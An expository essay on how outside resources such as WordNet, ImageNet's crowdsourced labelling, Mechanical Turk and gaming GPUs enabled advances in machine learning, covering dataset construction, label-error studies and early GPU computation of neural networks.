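# Outside contributions to machine learning: datasets, hardware and infrastructure

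## What counts as an outside contribution, and what counts as a resource

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It underlies current image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Machine-learning researchers have relied a good deal on things that people made for other purposes. For example, the Princeton psychologist George Miller and his colleagues built WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. Nvidia designed graphics chips for video games. The nonprofit Common Crawl has kept a free archive of web pages since 2008.

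Did the outsiders who changed machine learning bring ideas about how a machine could learn, or things that people already in the field could use? Anyone who wants outsiders to help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, might learn from this history what sort of help to look for.

Sorting the cases takes some definitions, and those depend on what a learning system needs in order to learn.

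### How a neural network learns

Most current systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions built from simple units. A network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*. In the review article *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs and describe training as a loop.

Someone first collects a large set of images and attaches to each a *label*, which is the right answer: "house", say, or "dog". The network takes in an image as a grid of numbers and puts out one score for each category. Before training the scores are close to worthless. An error measure turns the gap between the scores and the label into a single number. The training program then works out, for every weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. This list of slopes is the *gradient*. The program moves each weight a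 small step in the direction that lowers the error, takes another handful of images, and repeats until the average error stops falling. In symbols, with $E$ for the error and $\eta$ for the size of the step:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

A network with one weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the output be $y = wx$ and the error $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, where $t$ is the right answer. Take an input of 2, a right answer of 3 and a starting weight of 0.5. The output is 1 and the error is 2. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is $(y-t)x = -4$, so a slightly larger weight would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8 and the error falls to 0.72.

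Real networks do this for an enormous number of weights at once. In 2015, LeCun and his co-authors wrote of hundreds of millions of weights and as many labelled examples. The units sit in layers, and each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). Computing a layer's sums means multiplying a matrix of weights by a list of inputs. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and every unit connects to every input, this takes a million multiplications for a single example. To find the gradient, the program works backwards from the last layer to the first. This procedure, called *backpropagation*, consists largely of more weighted sums, so training is mostly matrix multiplication. The sums within one layer do not depend on each other, so a chip with many small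 processors can compute them at the same time.

Two types of network come up repeatedly in this history. A *convolutional network* applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can detect a feature wherever it appears. A *language model* assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, given the tokens before it, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) sets out formally. *Tokens* are the short pieces, often words or parts of words, that a program cuts the text into beforehand. A language model goes through the same training loop, but nobody has to write labels because the text already contains the next token.

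### Four inputs

The loop needs a *method*: a design for the network and a procedure for adjusting its weights. In the 1960s nobody knew an efficient way to train a network of several layers, and more images would not have helped. Enthusiasm for neural networks returned after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation in 1986, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

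By the mid-1990s banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to read cheques, but when researchers tried neural networks on larger and more complicated pictures, the results were poor because they lacked enough data and computing power. A system that recognises dogs has to cope with different breeds, seen from different angles, standing still or chasing a ball. Li and Krishna (2022) point out in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that people can often generalise from a few examples, whereas computers need a great many. The shortage of computing power was later eased by graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. LeCun and colleagues credit GPUs with letting speech researchers train networks 10 or 20 times faster.

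Fei-Fei Li, the computer-vision researcher who led the image collection ImageNet, has named neural networks, big data and GPU computing as the three elements of modern AI. There is a good case for adding a fourth, the *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. It differs in kind from the other three because a laboratory can train a network without it, but a field with no benchmarks has trouble telling which of its methods work.

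Much of machine learning research is trial and error, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains how researchers guard against misleading results. They divide their examples into a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure how it performs on examples it hasn't seen. A benchmark keeps this division the same for everyone over the years. The protection is imperfect, because researchers who repeatedly refine a system in response to its score on one test set end up fitting the system to that test. They may notice only when someone collects new examples.

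*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which in the late 1980s adopted what people now call the Common Task Framework and set concrete learning problems in place of grand claims about general intelligence. Bill Highleyman had outlined many of the framework's principles in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters. The statistician David Donoho has argued that common tasks are a primary factor in machine learning's success, and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt has called benchmarking a fundamental force in the field's research. Nobody can test these interpretations of history directly, but machine learning for the physical sciences offers a rough comparison because it developed without a common standard. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports weak baselines,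 reporting bias and inconsistent evaluations there. That paper exists to promote a common framework, so its diagnosis is not impartial, but a shared test with a fixed scoring rule would expose the faults it lists.

Benchmark rankings of models are stable only when all the models learned from the same training data, a condition *Position* (2025) stresses in discussing Hardt's argument. A contest organiser who wants to compare methods therefore has to supply the training examples as well as the test, so one collection of images can provide two of the four inputs.

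### The definitions

An *outside contribution* is something made by people who were not doing machine-learning research at the time, regardless of their degrees or later careers.

What they contributed may be an *idea*, which here means a new method, model or theory of how a machine can learn. Backpropagation is an idea. Or it may be an *enabling resource*: data, hardware, software or a service that lets researchers carry out or test a method, without itself being a method of learning. A GPU is a resource, and so is a benchmark. (The Common Task Framework fits neither definition comfortably, since it is a rule for organising research. The benchmarks that people built under it are plainly resources.)

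Some resources are *purpose-built* for machine learning, while a *by-product resource* is one that somebody made and paid for to serve another purpose. One example is CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing general programs for its GPUs. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, hoped scientists would use it for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and Understanding AI reports that he was not specifically thinking about neural networks when he created it.

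By-products are rarely usable as they are. *Conversion* is the work of turning one into training data, a benchmark or a computing tool, and it can be most of the labour. The *lag* is the number of years between the creation of a resource or idea and the advance that relied on it. Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006, and AlexNet, a neural network trained with it, won the ImageNet contest in 2012, a lag of six years.

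The hardest term is *decisive*. A contribution is decisive if the advance would probably have come years later without it. The evidence for this is always indirect, because the claim is about a history that did not happen. Understanding AI makes a stronger claim, that AlexNet would not have succeeded without ImageNet and would not have been possible without CUDA. Read literally, that is hard to defend, because another group might have assembled a different large image collection or found another way to program the chips. A delay is easier to argue about, and occasionally somebody estimated one at the time. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that labelling ImageNet with hired undergraduates would take more than 18 years. With Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, it took two. The 16-year difference suggests that the delay would have been long, but it is not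 a measurement of the delay, because they might have found a third way.

Several contributions to one advance can all be decisive. Research stalls when any input is missing, so dividing the credit into percentages that add up to a hundred makes no sense.

### Two hard cases

WordNet looks at first like an idea. Miller, Fellbaum and colleagues (1988), in *WordNet*, presented it as a test of psychological theories about how people store words in memory, and held that its success would show those theories to be adequate. Psychologists often illustrated a hypothesis with fifty or a hundred words and left the reader to apply it to the rest of the language. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993), in *Introduction to WordNet*, wrote that they built WordNet partly to test such hypotheses on the whole common vocabulary, and that only the most robust had survived.

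Li's team needed names for kinds of object, and they used WordNet as an ordered list of tens of thousands of nouns. One way to classify a case like this is to ask whether the later use would still have been possible if the theory behind the original work had failed. By that test, WordNet was a resource. Miller's group wrote in 1988, long before ImageNet, that even if the theories needed revising or replacing, the database would still be adaptable to practical applications.

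A fair objection to classing WordNet as a resource is that a psychological theory shaped it. Psychologists had found that people take longer to confirm that a canary is an animal than that it is a bird, and read this as evidence that memory arranges concepts in levels. WordNet has such levels, in which a maple is a kind of tree and a tree is a kind of plant. Li's team used broader and narrower terms of this sort when they searched the web for pictures, so they did get some benefit from the psychology. But the theory was about how people remember words, and it was not part of how any network learned from the pictures. If somebody had designed a network around the same theory, WordNet's makers would have contributed an idea to that network. The classification depends on how a work is used, so the same work can be classed either way.

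WordNet's makers were psychologists and linguists who also paid attention to computers. In *Dictionaries of the Mind*, a 1985 paper for computational linguists, Miller asked how a computer should organise words for rapid retrieval and how human memory does it. Neither question is about learning from examples, so WordNet counts as an outside contribution, though not from very far outside the field.

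ImageNet is hard to classify for a different reason. Li was an insider who had trained her own recognition algorithms on an earlier image collection, Caltech 101, before she began ImageNet. She was hardly thinking about neural networks, but if only neural-network researchers counted as insiders, every machine-learning researcher who preferred a rival method would be an outsider, and the question about outsiders would be pointless. ImageNet as a whole is therefore a purpose-built resource from inside the field, though its parts have other origins.

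| Part of ImageNet | Who made it | For what purpose | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories from WordNet | Psychologists and linguists at Princeton | Testing theories of word memory | Outside; by-product resource |
| Photographs on the web | The people who posted them | Their own, unconnected with the project | Outside; by-product resource |
| Mechanical Turk | Amazon | Hiring online workers for small tasks | Outside; by-product resource |
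| Selection and labelling of images | Li's team, with hired workers | Training and testing object recognition | Inside; conversion |
| Annual contest | Li's team | Comparing methods | Inside; purpose-built resource |

The table's row on labelling credits the team that designed the task and paid for it. This is a judgement, because about fifty thousand people did the work and almost none of them can have been machine-learning researchers. But crediting them would make any dataset made with hired labour an outside contribution.

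One more ingredient does not fit in the table because it was an idea. Li and her collaborators started from the assumption that even the best algorithm would generalise badly if its data did not reflect the real world. Li and Krishna recall that most of their colleagues were paying attention to models at the time. The assumption meets the definition of an idea because it is a claim about how machines learn, and it came from an insider.

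Giving ImageNet a single label would therefore distort any count. Counting it as "inside" leaves out Miller's group and Amazon, while counting it as "outside" credits them with Li's bet and the years of conversion. For each case, one has to ask who made each part and for what purpose.

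## WordNet and ImageNet, 1985 to 2011

### A dictionary built to test theories of memory

George Miller, one of the founders of cognitive psychology, began building WordNet with colleagues at Princeton in 1985. An alphabetical dictionary helps people who already know which word they want, so the group first planned a fairly small tool for searching by meaning, to be used alongside an ordinary dictionary on a computer. The project outgrew this plan, and Miller and his colleagues later described WordNet as a dictionary based on what psychologists had learned about memory for words.

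Miller hypothesized that the mind keeps words in a network and connects each one to others with related meanings. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) reports that experiments eventually supported him by showing that people recalled "house" more quickly if they had just seen "dwelling". In 1988 Miller and colleagues explained why they distrusted the usual tests on small samples of words. A theorist can find words to fit almost any plausible pattern, and even a long list of good examples can't rule out counterexamples. Their own test was whether sets of synonyms, joined by labelled links, could represent a realistically large part of English.

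The Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Institute and the James S. McDonnell Foundation paid for the work. The Navy's share came from a research programme on manpower, personnel and training.

WordNet's basic design is a table that Miller's group called the *lexical matrix*. Each column is a word and each row is a meaning. A mark in a cell shows that people can use that word to express that meaning. The group's own example, the word "board", fills in a corner of it:

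| Meaning | board | plank | committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A piece of lumber | yes | yes | |
| A group of people assembled for some purpose | yes | | yes |
| Meals that someone provides regularly for money | yes | | |

Two marks in one column mean that the word is ambiguous, and two marks in one row mean that the words are synonyms. The words in a row make up a *synset*, a set of synonyms for one concept. So {board, plank} is one synset and {board, committee} is another. The third row has only one word, so WordNet's makers added a short definition, or *gloss*, to distinguish it from the other two.

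Miller's group assumed that people reading a synset knew English and needed only enough help to pick out the right meaning. They wrote that the gloss was not meant to teach a concept to somebody who lacked it. This was sensible in a dictionary for English speakers, but it became a weakness when other people used the glosses as instructions for sorting photographs.

Links between the rows record how the meanings relate. The most important link for nouns is "is a kind of", which WordNet uses wherever native speakers would accept a sentence such as "a maple is a kind of tree". The links run in one direction only, and they can be chained: a tree is a kind of plant, so a maple is too. A noun normally has a single broader term directly above it, so the nouns form a branching hierarchy. Each concept inherits the features of the one above and adds at least one of its own. A maple, for example, has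 all the features of a tree, and its hard wood distinguishes it from some other trees.

This hierarchy contains only nouns. When experimenters asked for the first word that came to mind after hearing a noun, people answered with another noun 79% of the time. They answered adjectives with adjectives 65% of the time and verbs with verbs 43% of the time. Miller's group took this as a sign that people organise the parts of speech differently in memory, which is why it kept them separate in WordNet. Anyone who later wanted a list of things in the world could therefore take just the nouns.

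In 1988 the WordNet group wrote that the database would be useful even if its theories failed. They expected people to consult it at a workstation, together with a machine-readable dictionary, for any task that required information about words. They did not expect it to be used with pictures. By the early 1990s WordNet held about 95,600 words and phrases in 70,100 synsets, and by the late 2000s it had around 80,000 synsets for nouns alone.

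### Li's plan and Fellbaum's part

Fei-Fei Li came to WordNet because of a problem in computer vision. ImageNet's website gives two motives for the project: researchers lacked a high-quality benchmark for sorting objects into categories, and they needed more data for their methods to generalise. Li's earlier collection, Caltech 101, had about 9,000 images in 101 categories, and researchers commonly trained on only 15 to 30 images per category. A flexible model can fit so few images almost perfectly and still fail on new ones.

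Li also had a target for the number of categories, drawn from the vision scientist Irving Biederman's estimate that an average person recognises roughly 30,000 kinds of object. Understanding AI reports that she became obsessed with the figure. She reasoned that a computer, like a child, would need to see a great many examples before it could recognise things at a glance. To collect them she needed a list of the world's objects, which WordNet already provided.

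Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had worked on WordNet since 1987, told Li about it, but accounts differ on when. According to Schwarz, they met in January 2007, when Li arrived at Princeton as an assistant professor and got the office next to Fellbaum's. In another account, they met in 2006, when Li was still teaching in Illinois and visited Princeton. In that account, Fellbaum had already thought of illustrating each word with a picture, and Li left the meeting wanting hundreds of pictures for each. The earlier date would mean Li had the idea before she took the Princeton job.

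This meeting probably mattered less than the story suggests. Another group of vision researchers used WordNet's nouns to collect 80 million tiny images from the web, and published the result in 2008. WordNet was free and well known by then, so Li would quite likely have come across it without Fellbaum. Fellbaum's larger contribution was the twenty years she and others had spent making WordNet.

Kai Li, a senior Princeton professor of computer systems who is not related to Fei-Fei Li, backed ImageNet when few others did. His student Jia Deng moved to the project and became the first author of the paper that introduced the dataset.

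### From a synset to a set of photographs

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, describe how they turned a dictionary entry into several hundred labelled pictures.

The ImageNet team started with WordNet's noun synsets and dropped concepts that nobody could photograph, such as "truth". They aimed to fill about 50,000 synsets with about 50 million images, and eventually filled 21,841 with about 14 million.

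They then sent each synset's synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team used WordNet to create more queries. If a word from a broader synset also appeared in the synset's gloss, they added it to the search term. WordNet's gloss for "whippet" describes a small, slender dog of greyhound type, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian using WordNets that other groups had built for those languages. After removing duplicates, they had over 10,000 candidates per synset on average. Only about 10% of image search results were correct at the time, so 10,000 candidates would yield around 1,000 good pictures, the upper end of what the team wanted.

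Finally, the team hired workers through Mechanical Turk to find those pictures among the other 9,000. Each worker saw a batch of candidates with the synset's gloss and a link to Wikipedia, and marked each picture that contained the object. The team wanted variety, so it told workers to accept pictures in which the object was partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

Workers made mistakes, and some ignored the instructions, so several people voted on every picture. The number of votes depended on how hard the category was. The team took a sample of images from each synset and had at least ten people vote on each one. From this sample they calculated how far a smaller number of votes could be trusted. These are some of their figures for two categories:

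| Votes so far | Probability that the image is a good "cat" | Probability that it is a good "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

For the remaining images, the ImageNet team collected votes until the probability that the label was correct passed a threshold. If the threshold were 0.95, two yes votes would be enough to accept a picture of a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat.

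This saves money by paying for extra votes only where people disagree. But the probabilities come from the votes of ten or more ordinary workers, and no cat expert checked them. If most workers share a misconception about what a Burmese cat looks like, more votes will only raise the system's confidence in the wrong label.

To check the result, the team sampled 80 synsets at different levels of the mammal and vehicle hierarchies and had a separate group of people verify the pictures. The group judged 99.7% of them correct. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, later checked 1,500 of the annual contest's test images by hand and found five errors, or about 0.3%, the same rate as before.

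### How much labour it took

Before using Mechanical Turk, Li planned to hire Princeton undergraduates. When that looked hopeless, the team considered letting vision algorithms choose the pictures, with people only correcting the results. They rejected this because a dataset made by algorithms could be no better than the best algorithms of the day, and they wanted to improve on those. By one account, a graduate student then mentioned Mechanical Turk to Li in a hallway.

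The calculation that ruled out the undergraduates appears on the slides of a 2017 talk by Li and Deng, in *Where have we been?* They assumed 40,000 synsets, 10,000 candidate images for each, three people to look at every image, and a speed of two images per second:

$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 3}{2} = 600{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

(The slide has a zero too many in the number of seconds, but 600 million is what the figures give, and it does come to 19 years.)

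Li's memoir, as Understanding AI relates it, gives an estimate of more than 18 years, and another account gives 90. The 18 and the 19 look like the same calculation. The 90 may be based on a similar one, though this is a guess, since no source explains it this way. Nineteen years is the time for one person working 24 hours a day, and someone who worked eight hours a day for 250 days a year would need about 83 years.

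If the memoir's 18 years is also a total for one person working nonstop, comparing it with the two years the project took with Mechanical Turk overstates the time saved. A hundred full-time workers could have done those 83 years of work in ten months, but at ten dollars an hour, which one account gives as the undergraduates' wage, the 167,000 hours would have cost nearly $1.7 million. Li reportedly failed to win any of the federal grants she applied for, and even with the cheaper online workers, her lab spent two years close to running out of money. Mechanical Turk gave a small lab access to a huge workforce that it could pay by the task and didn't have to recruit or manage. Without it, ImageNet would have needed far more funding or had to be much smaller.

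About 49,000 people from 167 countries sorted the images. Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole (2021), in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, argue that large vision datasets, including ImageNet, depend on making certain kinds of data labour invisible. The credits of the 2017 talk lend this some support, since they name several dozen academics but give only the number of Mechanical Turk workers. But the team was open about relying on these anonymous workers, and the 2009 paper describes their task in detail and treats their disagreements as useful information.

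### Who supplied what

WordNet supplied ImageNet's categories, the search terms, the extra words that widened the searches, and the instructions that workers read. Image search engines, which companies had built for the general public, cut billions of pictures down to about ten thousand per category. Li's team could use WordNet and the search engines, like the photographs and Mechanical Turk, without asking anyone to build something new.

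Researchers inside the field designed ImageNet, including its voting scheme, and decided to collect hundreds of images per category. They also secured the money. Google and Microsoft gave research grants to the two professors, and Intel, Yahoo and the US National Science Foundation further supported Kai Li's side. Web companies therefore helped pay for ImageNet as well as providing some of its raw material, though the researchers decided how to use the funds. A few months into the project, a mentor told Fei-Fei Li that she had taken the idea way too far, but she carried on for more than two years.

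The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, from the same period as ImageNet, also used WordNet's nouns and image search engines, but nobody sorted the results by hand. Deng and colleagues estimated that only 10% to 25% of the pictures in a typical synset were clean. The Tiny Images team had the same outside resources as Li's team, apart from Mechanical Turk, but left out most of the work of turning search results into a clean dataset.

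Deng and colleagues tested how much this mattered. They took pictures of 16 kinds of mammal from another dataset and had a program label each one with the most common category among the 100 most similar images in ImageNet. The program did better with the sorted images than with the raw search results. A more sophisticated method that used full-size pictures did much better still, but its results got worse when it was limited to 100 images per category. The tests were small and the researchers had an interest in the outcome, but the results suggest that the sorting, the resolution and the quantity each helped.

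The other dataset came from the ESP game, in which two strangers online saw the same picture and tried to type the same word. It produced millions of labels without WordNet. Players in a hurry chose obvious words, so they typed "bird" and hardly ever "sparrow". Their labels could also be ambiguous, since "bank" could mean a river bank or a financial institution. WordNet's synsets avoid both problems because they include the specific terms and give each meaning its own entry. Without WordNet, Li's team would have had to write their own list of this kind or settle for fewer and vaguer categories.

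Later researchers made much less use of the hierarchy. Deng and colleagues showed in 2009 that a program could recognise a category such as "dog" more reliably if it also used its scores for German shepherds and other breeds below it. Few people followed this up. For the contest, the organisers picked 1,000 synsets, none of which was a broader term for another, so the categories formed a list instead of a tree. In their 2017 talk, Li and Deng listed the neglect of the hierarchy among the outcomes they hadn't expected. The hierarchy was the part of WordNet that owed most to Miller's theory of memory, so its neglect is further evidence that machine learning researchers took a resource from him rather than an idea.

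### What came with the categories

Miller's group had tried to cover the common vocabulary of English, which includes many words for people, a lot of them rude. The 2011 release of ImageNet contained 2,832 categories of person, more than one in eight of the total. They included "bastard" and "redneck", each with photographs of real people, and words like "debtor" and "monolingual", which describe traits that nobody can see.

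These words are harmless in a dictionary, where an entry for "debtor" records that English speakers use the word, but labeling a photograph "debtor" makes a claim about the person in it. The voting scheme should have caught at least the categories that can't be seen in a photograph, and Deng and colleagues had noticed that workers failed to agree on any image for some synsets. The filter was evidently weak, since for hundreds of such categories enough workers agreed that the label fit a stranger in a photograph.

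The artist Trevor Paglen and the scholar Kate Crawford drew attention to the person categories in 2019, and ImageNet's makers then went through them. They had twelve graduate students flag offensive or sensitive terms, and they collected ratings of how easily each remaining word calls up an image. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, give the numbers:

| | Release of autumn 2011 | Release of winter 2021 |
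|---|---|---|
| All categories | 21,841 | 19,167 |
| Categories of person | 2,832 | 158 |
| Images | 14,197,087 | 13,153,500 |

The team removed 1,593 categories as potentially offensive and another 1,081 as not visual enough. Luccioni and Crawford think the clean-up fell short. They found 25,593 images from the removed categories still in the dataset under other labels, such as pictures from "cover girl" that remained under "G-string". The 158 categories that the team kept include "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking. Their broader objection, which no amount of filtering would resolve, is that no one should assign identities to people based on a photograph.

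Few model builders switched to the new release. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 image models in a popular public library, all trained on some version of the full dataset. Of the 20 models made after the 2021 release, only one used it. The sample comes from a single library, but it shows how hard it is to recall a free dataset once people have copies.

The contest was largely unaffected, because only three of its 1,000 categories are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Even so, 17% of its images show at least one face. The people in them had not agreed to take part, which is a drawback of using photographs posted for other purposes.

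The contest's categories have different faults. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) traced several of them to how Li's team had built the collection. In WordNet, "sunglass" means a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but that category and the separate category "sunglasses" both contain pictures of sunglasses. The category "tiger cat" means a domestic cat with a striped coat, but its pictures include South American wildcats and many tigers. When Kisel and colleagues ran the category's training images through a separate recognition program, it classified 24% of them as tigers.

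The lexical matrix helps to explain these mistakes. Each row is a synset, or single meaning, and each column is a word. A search engine works with words, so it returns pictures for every meaning a word has. "Tiger cat" appears in two WordNet synsets, one for the striped pet and one for a wildcat, and a search for it finds both animals. The searches therefore brought back the ambiguity that Miller's group had removed, and the team relied on workers to remove it again using glosses that were never meant to teach anyone a concept.

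The workers' task made this harder. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that workers judged one label at a time, ignored any other objects in the picture, and didn't know the other categories. A worker who doesn't know that "tiger" is also an option may well say yes when asked whether a picture of a tiger shows a "tiger cat".

Kisel and colleagues suggest that WordNet may not have been the best foundation for ImageNet, because its definitions are not precise enough. This criticism is fair for "laptop" and "notebook", which have separate synsets with overlapping definitions, but less so for "sunglass", which WordNet defined clearly before the definition was lost during the conversion. It is also hard to name a better list available in 2007.

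WordNet is only partly responsible for the contest's many animals, though people tend to blame it. The dictionary had an unusual number of dogs, and ImageNet already had 147 categories of them in 2009. But in 2012 the contest's organisers chose to replace 90 of their categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which brought the total to 120 breeds among 1,000 categories. Ordinary workers are bad at such distinctions. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) summarises a study in which ecologists helped to check 13,450 images from 269 categories, most of them wild animals. The labels were wrong for 12% of the images, and in some categories for more than 90%.

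### How many labels are wrong

Most people use the contest's validation set of 50,000 images for testing. Researchers have checked its labels several times, and their results differ widely. An earlier estimate was that 6% of the labels were wrong. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports a new set of labels for these images and notes that some categories distinguish between essentially identical groups of pictures. Kisel and colleagues compared the corrections from earlier studies and found that they often differed from one another as well as from the original labels.

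Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough check so far in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven people to go through the validation set, with suggestions from image-recognition programs, and mark every prominent object from the 1,000 categories. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any category. A third of the images should have more than one label. One picture labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert. The team could identify it only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

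ImageNet's makers found errors in 0.3% of their images, while Volkov and colleagues found them in 12%. Differences between the images can't explain much of this gap, since Russakovsky and colleagues had randomly split one pool of images into the validation set and the test set that they checked. Most of it must come from different standards of judgement. A person who asks whether the snake could be a horned viper will accept the label, while a person who compares it with every similar snake may not. Volkov and colleagues also rewrote some definitions as they went, so their 12% depends partly on their own choices, and they concede that none of their annotators was a wildlife expert.

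The label errors probably mattered little in the early years of the contest, because the programs of 2010 and 2011 made so many mistakes of their own that correcting the labels would hardly have changed the results. The errors matter more now that the best models get around nine images in ten right. With the corrected labels, the measured accuracy of models trained on labelled images rises by at most 1.2 percentage points, but that of large models trained on both text and images rises by five or six. The likely reason is that networks trained on ImageNet's own labels have learned to reproduce patterns in those labels, including the errors, which the old labels count as correct. A researcher who compares the two types of model on the old labels will therefore underrate the models trained on text and images.

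The errors have also spread to newer tests. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that existing models tend to get wrong. Of the 5,464 images that could be compared with the new annotations, 32% had no correct label. Selecting images that models get wrong finds mislabelled images as well as difficult ones.

### A cool reception

Researchers ignored ImageNet at first because most of them doubted that anyone needed so much data, not because of these faults. The leading computer-vision conference accepted the 2009 paper only as a poster, so the team stood beside a large printed summary and handed out ImageNet pens to attract attention. Deng recalled people asking why anyone would attempt thousands of objects when programs could not yet recognise one well.

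The question was reasonable, because the methods in fashion had been developed on small datasets and there was little evidence that a thousand times more pictures would improve them much. Professional incentives also discouraged collecting datasets. Olga Russakovsky, who joined the project as a graduate student at Stanford, told Schwarz that prestige came from building models and that most people couldn't see why collecting a dataset would be intellectually interesting. According to Deng, many computer scientists did study large collections of data, but they wanted to index and retrieve information on the web.

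Li responded by organising a contest. She modelled it on PASCAL VOC, a European competition that had run since 2005 and used 20 object categories. The team cut ImageNet to 1,000 categories and about 1.4 million images so that contestants could handle it. The first contest, in 2010, drew 35 entries from 11 teams. The second drew 29 entries, and its winner barely improved on the previous year's. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right that the dataset was too much for most algorithms. By the end of 2011, two years after ImageNet's release, nobody had entered the contest with a deep neural network.

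## Gaming graphics chips and CUDA, 1999 to 2026

Training a deep network on a million photographs would have taken impractically long on an ordinary processor, which partly explains why nobody had entered one in the ImageNet contest by 2011. Graphics chips that were fast enough were already on sale, mostly to video game players.

### One short calculation, many times over

A computer's main processor, the CPU, works through its instructions more or less in order. Games need many pixel colours calculated quickly. Peddie (2017) notes in *How Did We Ever Live without GPUs?* that a high-definition screen has over two million pixels, most of which may need refreshing at least 30 times a second. That comes to about 60 million colours a second. The program that calculates each colour is short, is the same for every pixel on a surface, and doesn't depend on the colours of neighbouring pixels. A GPU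 therefore has many small processors that colour different parts of the screen at once.

The sums in one layer of a neural network are independent in the same way. Take a layer of two units with three inputs each, and give it two examples together. The rows of the first matrix below are the weights of the two units, and the columns of the second are the two examples:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\2&-1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&4\\3&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}7&11\\12&4\end{pmatrix}$$

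The 7 is the first unit's sum for the first example, 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 3. The other three results are calculated the same way from different numbers, so four processors could work them out simultaneously. Twelve processors could do all twelve multiplications in one step. Adding the three products for each result would then take two more steps, for a total of three. A single processor would need 20 steps, for twelve multiplications and eight additions. With 1,000 units, 1,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, there are a billion multiplications, which could in principle still all be done at once.

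Other parts of training have to happen in sequence. A layer needs the results of the layer below, and each adjustment of the weights starts from the previous one. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, wrote that this made their networks a poor fit for a common way of dividing the work, in which each processor takes a portion of the examples and the program combines the results centrally. They needed to divide the arithmetic inside a single adjustment. GPUs are good at this because their designers devote most of the transistors to arithmetic, leaving few for the memory caches and control circuits that help a CPU run more varied programs.

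### Arithmetic disguised as drawing

Early graphics chips could carry out only the steps their designers had wired in. Programmable *shaders*, which Peddie's *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (2026) dates to around 2001, let game developers write some of those steps themselves. A vertex shader places the corners of the triangles that make up a scene, and a pixel shader calculates the colour of each pixel inside them. The card stores a colour as four numbers, but a programmer can use those numbers to represent other data.

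(Accounts of the GPU's origin differ. Understanding AI credits Nvidia with inventing it in 1999. Peddie traces truly programmable graphics chips to a Texas Instruments product of 1986, and has a company called 3Dlabs using the abbreviation before Nvidia's marketing made it famous.)

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, wanted a faster way to find text in pictures and video. Their network used an 11-by-11 window of pixels to decide whether a pixel belonged to text, and it had to repeat this across the whole image. They stored the weights as one *texture*, an image that a game would normally paste onto a surface, and the inputs as another. Then they had the card draw a rectangle that filled the screen, with each pixel standing for one entry of the result. The pixel shader multiplied a row of the first texture by a column of the second, added up the products, and wrote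 the total where a colour would normally go. With the small matrices above, the picture would be two pixels wide and two high, with the colours 7, 11, 12 and 4. Another round of drawing applied the layer's simple function, and the finished picture became the input texture for the next layer. Oh and Jung took the matrix method from a chapter in *Shader X 2*, a book for graphics programmers.

The CPU took 11.743 seconds and the GPU took 0.53 (the table gives no units, but these are presumably seconds), a speed-up of about 22 times. Even in this first example, the card spent most of its time getting the data into place, with 0.469 seconds going to preparing the textures. The arithmetic alone was over 190 times faster than on the CPU. Oh and Jung did not say how well they had optimised the CPU version, and they only ran a network they had already trained.

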